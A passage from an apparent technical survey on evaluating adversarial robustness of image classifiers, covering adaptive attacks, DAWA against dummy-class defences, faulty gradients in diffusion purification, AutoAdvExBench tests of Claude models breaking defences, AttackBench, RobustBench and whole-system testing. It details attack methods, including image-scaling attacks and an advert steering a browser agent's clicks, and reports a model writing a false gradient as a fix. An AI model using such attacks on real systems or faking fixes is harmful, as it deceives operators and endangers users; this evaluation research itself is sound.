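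A weak attack can also make adversarial training less effective, as happened with thermometer encoding. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The model had learned to resist only the developers' attack, which worked poorly on the encoded pixels.

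### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of developers who ran adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the developers of almost all of them had run an adaptive test. Most of the defences ended up no more robust than an undefended baseline.

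The repairs needed no new techniques. Developers had often tested their defences with attacks that broke earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. The table lists Tramèr and colleagues' lessons and the number of defences that illustrate each.

| Lesson | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the important parts and target them | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack simpler, such as a target label | 6 |
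| Make sure the loss is consistent | 5 |
| Try other ways to optimise the loss, including black-box methods | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training | 3 |

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences because each illustrated a different idea, so the sample was not random. They included every defence they had selected, whatever the result, and the developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

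Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Not every defence needs a custom attack, though. AutoAttack, with its fixed settings, greatly reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen.

### Dummy classes

AutoAttack can also fail because a defence changes what counts as an error. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed DUCAT, which pairs every label with a *dummy class*, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 logits instead of 10. Training mainly steers ordinary images towards the real label and attacked images towards its dummy. When the model predicts a dummy class, the system converts it to the real label, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat".

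Wang and colleagues reported that when they added DUCAT to PGD-AT (ordinary adversarial training with PGD), clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 58.6%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, argue that AutoAttack was pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog", the highest of the rest. The usual margin compares "cat" with its closest rival, "dummy cat", so an attack can remove it by raising the dummy. At logits of 2.9, 3.1 and 1.2, the attack appears to have succeeded, but the system still answers "cat". The margin that matters is

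max(true label's logit, its dummy's logit) − highest other logit,

which has only fallen from 3 to 1.9.

Their attack, DAWA, lowers both logits of the pair together. With z_y for the true label's logit and z_d for its dummy's, it maximises

α × cross-entropy for y + (1 − α) × cross-entropy for d,

α = 1/(1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_d))).

The weight α directs more of the attack at whichever of the two has the higher logit. With c = 2, close to the best value they found, α is 0.88 for the original logits above and 0.40 once the dummy's logit is higher. DAWA also divides all the logits by the gap between the highest two, which prevents rounding from reducing the gradient to zero.

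The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training. The last column is for a longer version of DAWA, with 1,000 steps and several target labels.

| Data set and training | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, with DUCAT | Longer DAWA, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 46.7% | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.7% | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
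| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.7% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.0% | 25.2% | 16.6% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.0% | 27.4% | 20.9% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.4% | 25.7% | 19.2% | 14.2% |

In every row, the model with DUCAT is less robust under DAWA than the model without DUCAT is under AutoAttack, so DUCAT seems to have made these models easier to attack.

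The paper's figures don't fully agree. For the first row of the table, a chart gives 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA, instead of 58.61% and 29.52%. In both sets of figures, accuracy under the longer DAWA is roughly half that under AutoAttack. It is unclear whether another group has reproduced the result, but anyone with the model and the altered images should be able to do so easily.

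A simpler test that would help explain the gap is to run AutoAttack after replacing each pair of logits with the higher of the two. This replacement leaves every final answer unchanged and gives AutoAttack ten ordinary labels to attack. Yu and colleagues don't list this as a separate test, so their results don't show how much of the improvement requires a new loss.

### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

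A *diffusion model* learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. *Diffusion purification* adds noise to an input to drown out the attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the result to a classifier. This defence is hard to attack because the process is random and because calculating a gradient through all the steps takes a lot of memory.

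Early evaluations of diffusion purification reported high robustness. Lee and Kim questioned these results in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) because the attacks had often been designed for adversarially trained models. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack for diffusion purification and found that a shorter diffusion process was more vulnerable, partly because its gradients are easier to compute. *ADBM* (2024) again judged the existing adaptive tests insufficient and used full gradients with many random draws.

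Researchers also began to doubt that diffusion-based purification removes the attacker's changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested it against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that the defence relies on randomness to hide effective attack directions and can't clean the image.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in all the earlier code for computing exact gradients. To save memory, such code stores only the intermediate images and repeats each calculation during the backward pass. In some versions, rounding errors gave the repeated steps slightly different time values from the original ones. Others averaged too few random draws. Some purifiers use the original input to guide the cleaning, and the gradient calculation left out this effect of the input on the output.

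The last fault matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. After restoring the missing gradient, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when the system took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single wrong copy counted as a successful attack. The second rule is very strict, because an image with a 2% error rate per copy would fail 92% of the time.

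Kassis and colleagues ran several attacks on DiffPure, one of the original purifiers, with old and corrected gradients. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with ten purified copies per image.

| Attack | Old gradients, any copy wrong | Corrected gradients, any copy wrong | Corrected gradients, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 36.9% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
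| DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% | 39.5% |
| DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% | 38.3% |

The two results in the first row are not fully comparable, because the old one used PGD and the new one used AutoAttack. In the other two rows the attack is nominally the same and accuracy still falls by more than half, so faulty gradients inflated the earlier figures. Testing only one purified copy also inflated them. With one copy, an earlier study had reported 62.1% accuracy for DiffPure, and Kassis and colleagues still measured 48.1% with corrected gradients.

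Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all purifications can mislead an attack, and that the attack should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that this brings no benefit once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote results support them, but when one misclassified copy was enough to count an image as broken, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 test images than the standard attack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, which is possible but not obvious for a gap of seven percentage points.

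Kassis and colleagues replaced the ℓ∞ limit with a limit on how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which DiffPure's added noise hides less well. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 under a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet with fewer copies. Because the threat model is different, these figures don't show that DiffPure's robust accuracy is 3% under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

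*TARO* (2026), a later paper from another group, uses the same attack and reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10. It also reports that the new purifier it proposes is substantially more robust, but given how earlier claims of this kind turned out, that claim needs independent testing.

### Can AI systems break defences unaided?

If an AI system could design adaptive attacks, evaluators could test every new defence with little human effort. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this ability on 75 implementations of published defences. They took 24 from a self-study course whose teachers had rewritten each defence to be short and easy to analyse. The other 51 were research code. To find them, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and identified 211 distinct defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these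 to run, but some had several versions, which brought the total to 51.

The AI system received the code, 1,000 images and a standard ℓ∞ budget. It could write and run programs, and it succeeded if it reduced the model's accuracy to less than half the original. The researchers divided the work into four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, then extend the attack to PGD.

| Model | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
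|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 13% or 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (about 21%) |

The paper reports Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on research code as both 6 and 9 defences out of 51. With either figure, success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on research code, and the model that did better on the exercises did worse on the research code.

Much of the difficulty came before the attack stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, and carried out working FGSM attacks on 13 and working PGD attacks on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, which involves only running the defence, and another nine came at the second. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions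 that this version didn't have.

The later failures look more like the ones human evaluators make. When a defence had a non-differentiable step, the model often couldn't find a good differentiable substitute for it. In one case, it wrote a false gradient that added up the input pixels. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the model never identified a correct fix. Giving it the paper that had broken the defence did not help much.

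These results date from March 2025, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. They show what made the task hard then, not what AI systems can do now. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so even a modest success rate could make such a system useful as a first check. If it failed to break a defence, that would be little evidence that the defence is robust.

### Fixed and adaptive tests together

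One objection to adaptive attacks is that the result depends on who designs them and how much effort they put in. An expert might spend a month on one defence and an afternoon on another, and the second would then look more robust. Developers who test their own defences also have little incentive to keep looking for a better attack. A fixed test such as AutoAttack avoids both problems.

The attacker's skill affects only how many errors an attack misses, because an adversarial example within the perturbation budget is valid no matter who found it. The dependence on skill is therefore no reason to ignore a low robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, but it is a good reason to distrust a high one and to be careful when ranking two defences whose adaptive tests differ in quality.

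A worse problem with using only a fixed test is that a developer can build a defence that happens to defeat it. With AutoAttack alone, PGD-AT looks better with DUCAT (58.6%) than without it (46.7%), but adding DAWA to the test reverses the order.

Running both is therefore best, as in the earlier procedure for a large compute budget. The fixed test allows comparison with other models and sometimes breaks a defence without further work. The adaptive attack then concentrates on the images for which the fixed test failed. If the two results differ greatly, the defence probably interferes with the fixed test, and its ranking on that test is weak evidence of its robustness.

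Evaluators can also make the adaptive test easier to judge. Tramèr and colleagues published their unsuccessful ideas as well as their final attacks, so readers could see what they had tried. The planted-error test described earlier gives some evidence of whether an attack can find errors in a particular defence. Releasing the trained model and code helps most, because it lets people with no stake in the defence try to break it.

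## How results compare across attacks, norms and budgets

The quality of a fixed test depends on the attacks in it, and choosing them requires comparing attacks. Papers that introduce an attack almost always report that it beats earlier ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to distrust these reports: researchers test on different models and measure success differently, they use code that nobody has checked against the original, and they allow some attacks more computation than others.

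### A fair comparison

One paper might report that attack A breaks 60% of images at 8/255, while another reports that attack B needs a median change of 6/255 to break an image. B therefore breaks at least half of its images at 8/255, but that share could be above or below A's 60%, and the papers may have used different models. To compare the attacks, an evaluator has to run both on the same models and images and use the same measure.

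The evaluator also has to give each attack the same amount of computation, and limiting the number of steps doesn't ensure this. A thousand ordinary gradient steps take 2,000 forward and backward passes. Five restarts bring the total to 10,000, and searching for the best ε or trade-off constant multiplies it again.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same rules. It used five CIFAR-10 models with all 10,000 test images and four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. Each attack had 2,000 passes through the model per image. A wrapper around the model counted the passes, stopped the attack at the limit and kept the smallest successful perturbation from any step, so attacks that returned only their last point were not penalised. Fixed-budget attacks such as Auto-PGD were run with a search over ε for the smallest successful perturbation, so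 that they could be compared with minimum-norm attacks.

AttackBench's ranking applies to runs of about 2,000 passes. The Carlini-Wagner attack can take 400,000 passes for one image and target, but here it was limited to 2,000 for its whole search over c, so a low rank doesn't show that it would do badly with more passes.

### The optimality index

AttackBench scores each attack by how close its robustness curve comes to the best curve that all the attacks produce together. For each image, the best curve uses the smallest successful change that any of them found. The score is

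optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves an area of clean accuracy × ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1.

The area under a curve is the average distance over the test images. An image that the model already gets wrong counts as 0, and a distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. The next table gives an example with three images, all classified correctly before the attack, and distances in steps of 1/255.

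| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 9, counted as 6 | 6 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4 |

Here ε₀ is 6 and clean accuracy is 1, so A scores (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4) = 0.83 and B scores (6 − 4.67)/(6 − 4) = 0.67.

These scores depend on which other attacks are in the comparison. If a third attack finds a change of size 1 on the first image, the best average falls to 3.67, which lowers A's score to 0.71 and B's to 0.57.

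A single very robust image can also give every attack a nearly perfect score. If the distances on the third image were 60 for A and 90 for B, ε₀ would be 60, and the scores would be 0.99 and 0.98. The attacks would still differ as much as before on the first two images. Two attacks with high scores only 0.01 apart can therefore differ substantially at the budget an evaluator cares about.

For each data set, Cinà and colleagues averaged each attack's score over the models. The table shows the two best attacks on CIFAR-10 for each norm. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the trade-off between the loss and the size of the perturbation as it runs. DDN is an ℓ2 attack that adjusts its budget as it runs, as FMN does.

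| Norm | Best attack | Second-best attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Untargeted Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

ℓ0 is the only norm in which one attack clearly leads. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size, and no first-place attack uses a fixed step size. When two scores are close, speed may matter more. For example, on ImageNet in ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 98% and PDPGD 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took about three times as long.

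In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley and colleagues split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss and the optimiser, and recombined them into 568 new ones. Which attacks did best depended heavily on the data, the model and the threat model. An attack that works best on photographs may therefore be a poor choice for malware or network traffic.

### The same attack in different libraries

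Evaluators usually take an attack from a public library instead of writing their own, and two libraries can offer very different attacks under the same name.

| Attack and data | One version | Another version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% | One starting point against five |
| Auto-PGD, ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | DLR loss against cross-entropy |
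| Auto-PGD, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR loss against cross-entropy |

ART's version starts from five points at every ε, so it used up its 2,000 passes before trying the smaller budgets. This isn't exactly an error, and with a higher limit the extra starting points might have helped. In the ImageNet rows, the original code does badly because of its default loss, which an evaluator could change with one setting.

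Cinà and colleagues also found that Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed during the projection step, and that the Torchattacks version of DeepFool could crash on certain labels. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack calculated the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracted them, which takes two backward passes where one is enough.

A bad default setting in an attack library is more dangerous than a crash because the attack still runs normally but gives a misleadingly high robust accuracy. To look for this problem, an evaluator can run the library's attack on a public model with a known result before testing a new one. If the attack leaves 60% accuracy on a model that others have reduced to 45%, the evaluator should check the loss and the number of restarts and passes.

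### Choosing an ensemble with a limit on computation

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so a combination should do better than any single attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combinations at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They used 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and tested the combinations on the other 13.

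The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks. Each could run untargeted or towards any of nine wrong labels, and five of the seven could also run from five random starting points. A single run could take up to 1,000 passes. An automatic procedure then built an ensemble for each norm:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each possible addition, such as 300 more passes of FMN, calculate how much it would raise the average optimality on the 17 models. Divide that gain by the number of passes it takes.
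3. Make the addition with the highest gain per pass.
4. Repeat until the ensemble reaches the limit or nothing improves it.

The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue the same run later. The largest ℓ∞ ensemble spends 7,500 of its 12,000 passes on minimum-norm Auto-PGD with two losses, 3,500 on PDPGD and 1,000 on FMN. The ensembles' average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the 13 test models and the 17 used to build them, so the procedure hadn't overfitted to those 17.

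The next table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models, at the standard ε for each norm. A positive reduction means that the ensemble found more errors than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack often needs far fewer passes because it stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it.

| Norm | At least as strong as AutoAttack on | Average reduction in robust accuracy | Range over the 13 models | AutoAttack's average passes per image |
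|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 models | 0.6 points | −0.3 to 2.5 | 1,565 |
| ℓ2 | 13 models | 1.5 points | 0 to 4.8 | 4,322 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 models | −0.2 points | −0.9 to 0.2 | 5,062 |

The largest drop was in the ℓ2 robust accuracy of an ImageNet model by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, which fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore missed errors on at least 48 of the 1,000 images, almost a quarter of those counted as robust. Three ImageNet models, with reductions of 3.9 to 4.8 points, account for most of the average ℓ2 reduction. The average reduction for the other ten models was about 0.7 points.

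Extra computation explains some of these gains. In ℓ1, the 12,000-pass ensemble used nearly eight times as many passes as AutoAttack, and the 4,000-pass ensemble was weaker than AutoAttack on 11 of the 13 models. The ℓ2 result is more convincing because the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on every test model while using slightly fewer passes on average. In ℓ∞, the ensemble used more than twice as many passes as AutoAttack and did slightly worse.

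That comparison covers only one ε per norm, whereas running the ensemble gives a whole robustness curve. AutoAttack is still the better choice for a figure at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the ensemble is better for an ℓ2 curve.

### One model under three norms

Differences between good attacks are small compared with differences between norms. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the standard budgets, for five CIFAR-10 models from the same study. Both models by Rade and colleagues use ResNet-18, a small network.

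| Model | Trained against | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Rade and colleagues, ℓ∞ version | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| Rade and colleagues, ℓ2 version | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The model by Gowal and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 66.5% when tested in ℓ∞, but an attacker who can make large changes to a few colour values would cause it to misclassify more than 90% of the same test images. Scionis and colleagues score the whole accuracy curve instead of a single ε, and by that measure the model ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ but between 13th and 16th in the other three norms.

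If the attacker may use any of the three kinds of change, a model's robust accuracy can't be higher than the lowest figure in its row. The ℓ2 version by Rade and colleagues has the highest such limit of the five models, at 43.1%. Its limit is higher than that of the model Maini and colleagues trained against all three norms, but the two models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that training on ℓ2 alone is better. The two versions by Rade and colleagues make a fairer comparison. The ℓ2 version is 37.8 points better than the other in ℓ1 and 13.5 points worse in ℓ∞.

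### Curves that cross

The ranking of two models can also change within one norm as ε grows. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues has 71.1% robust accuracy, against 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues. The Wang model's accuracy falls faster as the budget grows, and the Maini model is ahead at larger budgets. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that changed order above the standard ε, two ImageNet models. One leads by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger budgets.

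Across rankings at ten different perturbation budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm.

Changes in rank can exaggerate changes in robustness. The order depends mostly on clean accuracy when ε is very small, and when ε is so large that every model's accuracy under attack is close to zero, a handful of images can move a model several places. An evaluator should therefore consider the distance between the curves as well as their order. If 0.5 is the right budget, the 12-point gap there between the models by Wang and by Maini and colleagues matters a great deal, regardless of how the two models compare at 1.5.

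### Ranking defences by the whole curve

To avoid choosing one ε, Scionis and colleagues propose a *Defense Optimality Index*. They first construct an imaginary best defence, which has, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieved. The index is then

defence index = area under the model's curve / area under the imaginary defence's curve.

Both areas run up to the ε at which the imaginary defence's accuracy reaches zero. No distance is larger than that, so each area is again an average distance. Suppose two models, P and Q, have these distances on three images:

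| Image | P | Q | Imaginary best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4.33 |

P scores 4/4.33 = 0.92 and Q scores 3/4.33 = 0.69. Adding a model R with distances of 10, 1 and 1 raises the best defence's average to (10 + 4 + 6)/3 = 6.67, which lowers P's score to 0.60 and Q's to 0.45. A published score of 0.92 can't be interpreted without the list of models used to calculate it. Adding models can't change the order of P and Q, though, because both scores have the same denominator. Scionis and colleagues have released their set of models so that later defences can be scored against it.

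Even with a fixed list of models, a few very large distances can offset many small ones. In the example, R has the same average distance as P, so it also scores 0.60, although two of its three images are easy to break.

In ℓ2, the model by Maini and colleagues has an index of 60.4% and the one by Wang and colleagues 59.5%, which reverses their order at the standard budget. The index gives equal weight to every ε up to the limit, including budgets much larger than the expected attacker could use. It is useful for comparing models when the right budget is unknown, but if the threat model specifies a budget, robust accuracy at that budget is the better guide.

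Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to save computation. Suppose a developer has tested model A with 12,000 passes per image and wants to know whether a new model, B, is better. If B's curve is already below A's after 4,000 passes, the developer can reject B, since further attacks can only lower B's curve. In their example, they conclude that the model by Maini and colleagues is less robust than the one by Gowal and colleagues at every ℓ∞ budget, because its curve is always lower.

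That conclusion is a little too strong, because A's curve is also only an upper estimate, and a better attack on A might lower it below B's. The rule is safe when the gap is large and both models had the same kind of training, as in this example. It is riskier when A contains something that interferes with gradients, because the pool has only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't properly test such a model.

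### RobustBench

RobustBench, the best-known public comparison of defences, ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack at a standard ε. It is meant to separate real progress from overestimated robustness. RobustBench argues that adaptive attacks are valuable but take too long and can't be standardised, and that a standard test can still be accurate if the benchmark restricts which models may enter.

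RobustBench has three admission rules, and each one excludes a common cause of misleading gradients:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must generally not be zero. This excludes a classifier that rounds its input before using it.
- The model must always give the same output for the same input. This excludes defences that add random noise or pick a random crop.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. This excludes Defense-GAN, whose cleaning step is such a loop.

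A defence outside these rules could still be robust. The rules exclude it because AutoAttack's result would be hard to trust. Diffusion purification, for example, is random, and testing it reliably can take a lot of work.

The ranking also accepts results from stronger attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, partly to stop developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. Each model therefore has both an accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy. The ranking uses the latter, which is the lowest accuracy found in any accepted evaluation.

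In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a very large convolutional network from 2024 whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. On the same list, the model by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best entry from 2020 has 65.87%. For CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 labels, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

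A later paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), reports a higher score than the top CIFAR-10 entry. Its vision transformer kept 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. The model was not on the April list, so the AutoAttack figure is the developers' own. There is no obvious reason to suspect masked gradients, because the model is a standard transformer with ordinary adversarial training, but an independent test would help.

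The best ImageNet figure is less certain. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ budget, compared with 59.56% for the previous leader on RobustBench. The same method seemed to set a record on CIFAR-10 until an adaptive attack removed the gain. Without a similar attack on the ImageNet model, 59.56% is the safer figure for 2024. Better models may have appeared since.

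### When a gap between attacks matters

MeanSparse is a step that developers add to a finished robust model. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which is meant to block small adversarial changes but also flattens the gradient. The table compares models on RobustBench with and without such a step. The last row shows a different defence, which adds a *neural ODE* block (a layer that solves a differential equation). The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate list on RobustBench.

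| Added step and data | Without the step | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, top model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every added step seems to improve robustness by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but leaves the model slightly less robust than before under the best known attack. For MeanSparse, that attack was Auto-PGD with a smooth replacement for the added step on the backward pass. For the neural ODE block, it combined AutoAttack with adversarial examples made on the original model and transferred.

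In the first row, the two attacks on MeanSparse give results only 2.2 points apart, but the claimed improvement was 1.6 points, so the stronger attack reverses the comparison. A gap between attacks matters when it is as large as the claimed difference between two models and affects one model more than the other.

Most gaps on the list are much smaller. Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, 83 have the same figure in both columns. Another 11 differ by at most 0.13 points, which is too little to matter unless two models are almost tied. The remaining five differ by 0.37 to 11.1 points, and all five are models that add something to an ordinary network or change how it computes its answer. The largest gap is for k-winners-take-all, whose figure fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, mainly because researchers restarted Square Attack 30 times.

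Equal figures may only mean that nobody has submitted a better attack. The results from Scionis and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about conventional models, because their largest ensemble lowered AutoAttack's ℓ∞ figure by at most 0.5 points on any of their 30 models. Their ℓ2 results on ImageNet are less reassuring, because AutoAttack missed 4 to 5 points of error on three of those models even though they were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes.

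AutoAttack is reliable enough for choosing between two adversarially trained models with ℓ∞ scores of 60% and 65%. If the scores are 64.8% and 65%, a slightly better attack could easily reverse the order, so it is more sensible to treat the models as equal and choose on clean accuracy or speed. If one model has an added defence, evaluators need to run an adaptive attack before relying on even a 5-point lead.

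The standard is different when a developer has to meet a fixed requirement, such as at least 60% robust accuracy. A gap that affects every model equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can still move a model from 60.1% to 59.9%, which fails the requirement.

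## Testing the whole deployed system

Most of the robustness figures so far describe a model that receives the attacker's input directly. In a product, other software prepares the input and decides what to do with the model's answer. Depending on that software, a product built on a model with 60% robust accuracy could stop most attackers or almost none.

### How the surrounding steps change the result

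Most image classifiers expect pictures of one fixed size, so the product resizes or crops every upload, which can undo an attack. If an attacker raises one pixel's value by 8 and lowers its neighbour's by 8, the changes cancel when the product halves the picture's width by averaging the two pixels. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier researchers had often fed altered pictures straight into the target model. Attacks transferred from another model did less damage once each target model's usual resizing and cropping were restored.

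Resizing can also create a weakness that the model itself doesn't have. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack that makes small changes to a large picture so that it still looks normal at full size but shows something else when shrunk. Suppose a product shrinks a 2,240 × 2,240 upload to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100. An attacker who changes only those pixels, 1% of the total, controls everything the model receives. An evaluator who starts from 224 × 224 pictures would miss this attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reported a success rate of nearly 100% on vulnerable resizing methods, which at the time included the default settings of the popular libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV. Antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before shrinking, helps prevent the attack.

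The decision threshold affects how far an attacker has to move the model's score. In *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, the detector flags a file if its score reaches a set threshold. Suppose an attack lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.45. The file would get past a threshold of 0.5, but a cautious company with a threshold of 0.2 would still flag it. A company that uses 0.9 to avoid false alarms would let the file through even after a much weaker attack.

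Products that process video also combine answers from several frames. Suppose an altered stop sign has an independent 85% chance of fooling the model on each of five frames.

| When the car reacts to the stop sign | Wrong frames the attack needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Most frames show it | At least three | 97% |
| Any frame shows it | All five | 44% |
| Every frame shows it | At least one | Over 99.9% |

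Human reviewers can catch alterations that fool the model, but only if the product sends them the input. If a filter sends pictures that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer, an attacker will aim for a score below 0.3. An attacker might also push many harmless pictures into that range to overload the reviewers. A realistic test uses reviewers who work at their normal pace and don't know which inputs are part of the test.

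### Where to place the attack and what to score

The evaluator should make the change where the attacker would make it, and score the harm at the other end of the product.

1. List every step between what the attacker can touch and the harm, including steps that don't use machine learning.
2. Run unaltered inputs through the whole product, and record how often the harm happens anyway.
3. Search for an attack on any copy of the product that gives useful gradients or scores, with the steps before and after the model included where possible.
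4. Apply the result to the real sign, file or web page, and run the real product.
5. Count a success only if the harmful outcome happens.
6. If the attack fails, record what went into and came out of each step to find the one that stopped it. Adapt the attack to that step and try again.

| Product | What the attacker controls | What the model outputs | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign display in a car | Stickers on the sign | A label for each frame | The car passes a stop sign without displaying it |
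| Malware detector | The program file | A malware score | The program gets through and still does its damage |
| Payment screening | The payments they make | A fraud score | Money lost before the bank blocks the account |
| Assistant that operates a web browser | An advert on the page | The position of the next click | A click on the attacker's button |

Step 6 matters even when the product passes. If only the product's image resizing stops an attack, a routine software update could remove that protection. The evaluator should therefore report the model's own robust accuracy alongside the product's result.

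### Patches, stickers and changing views

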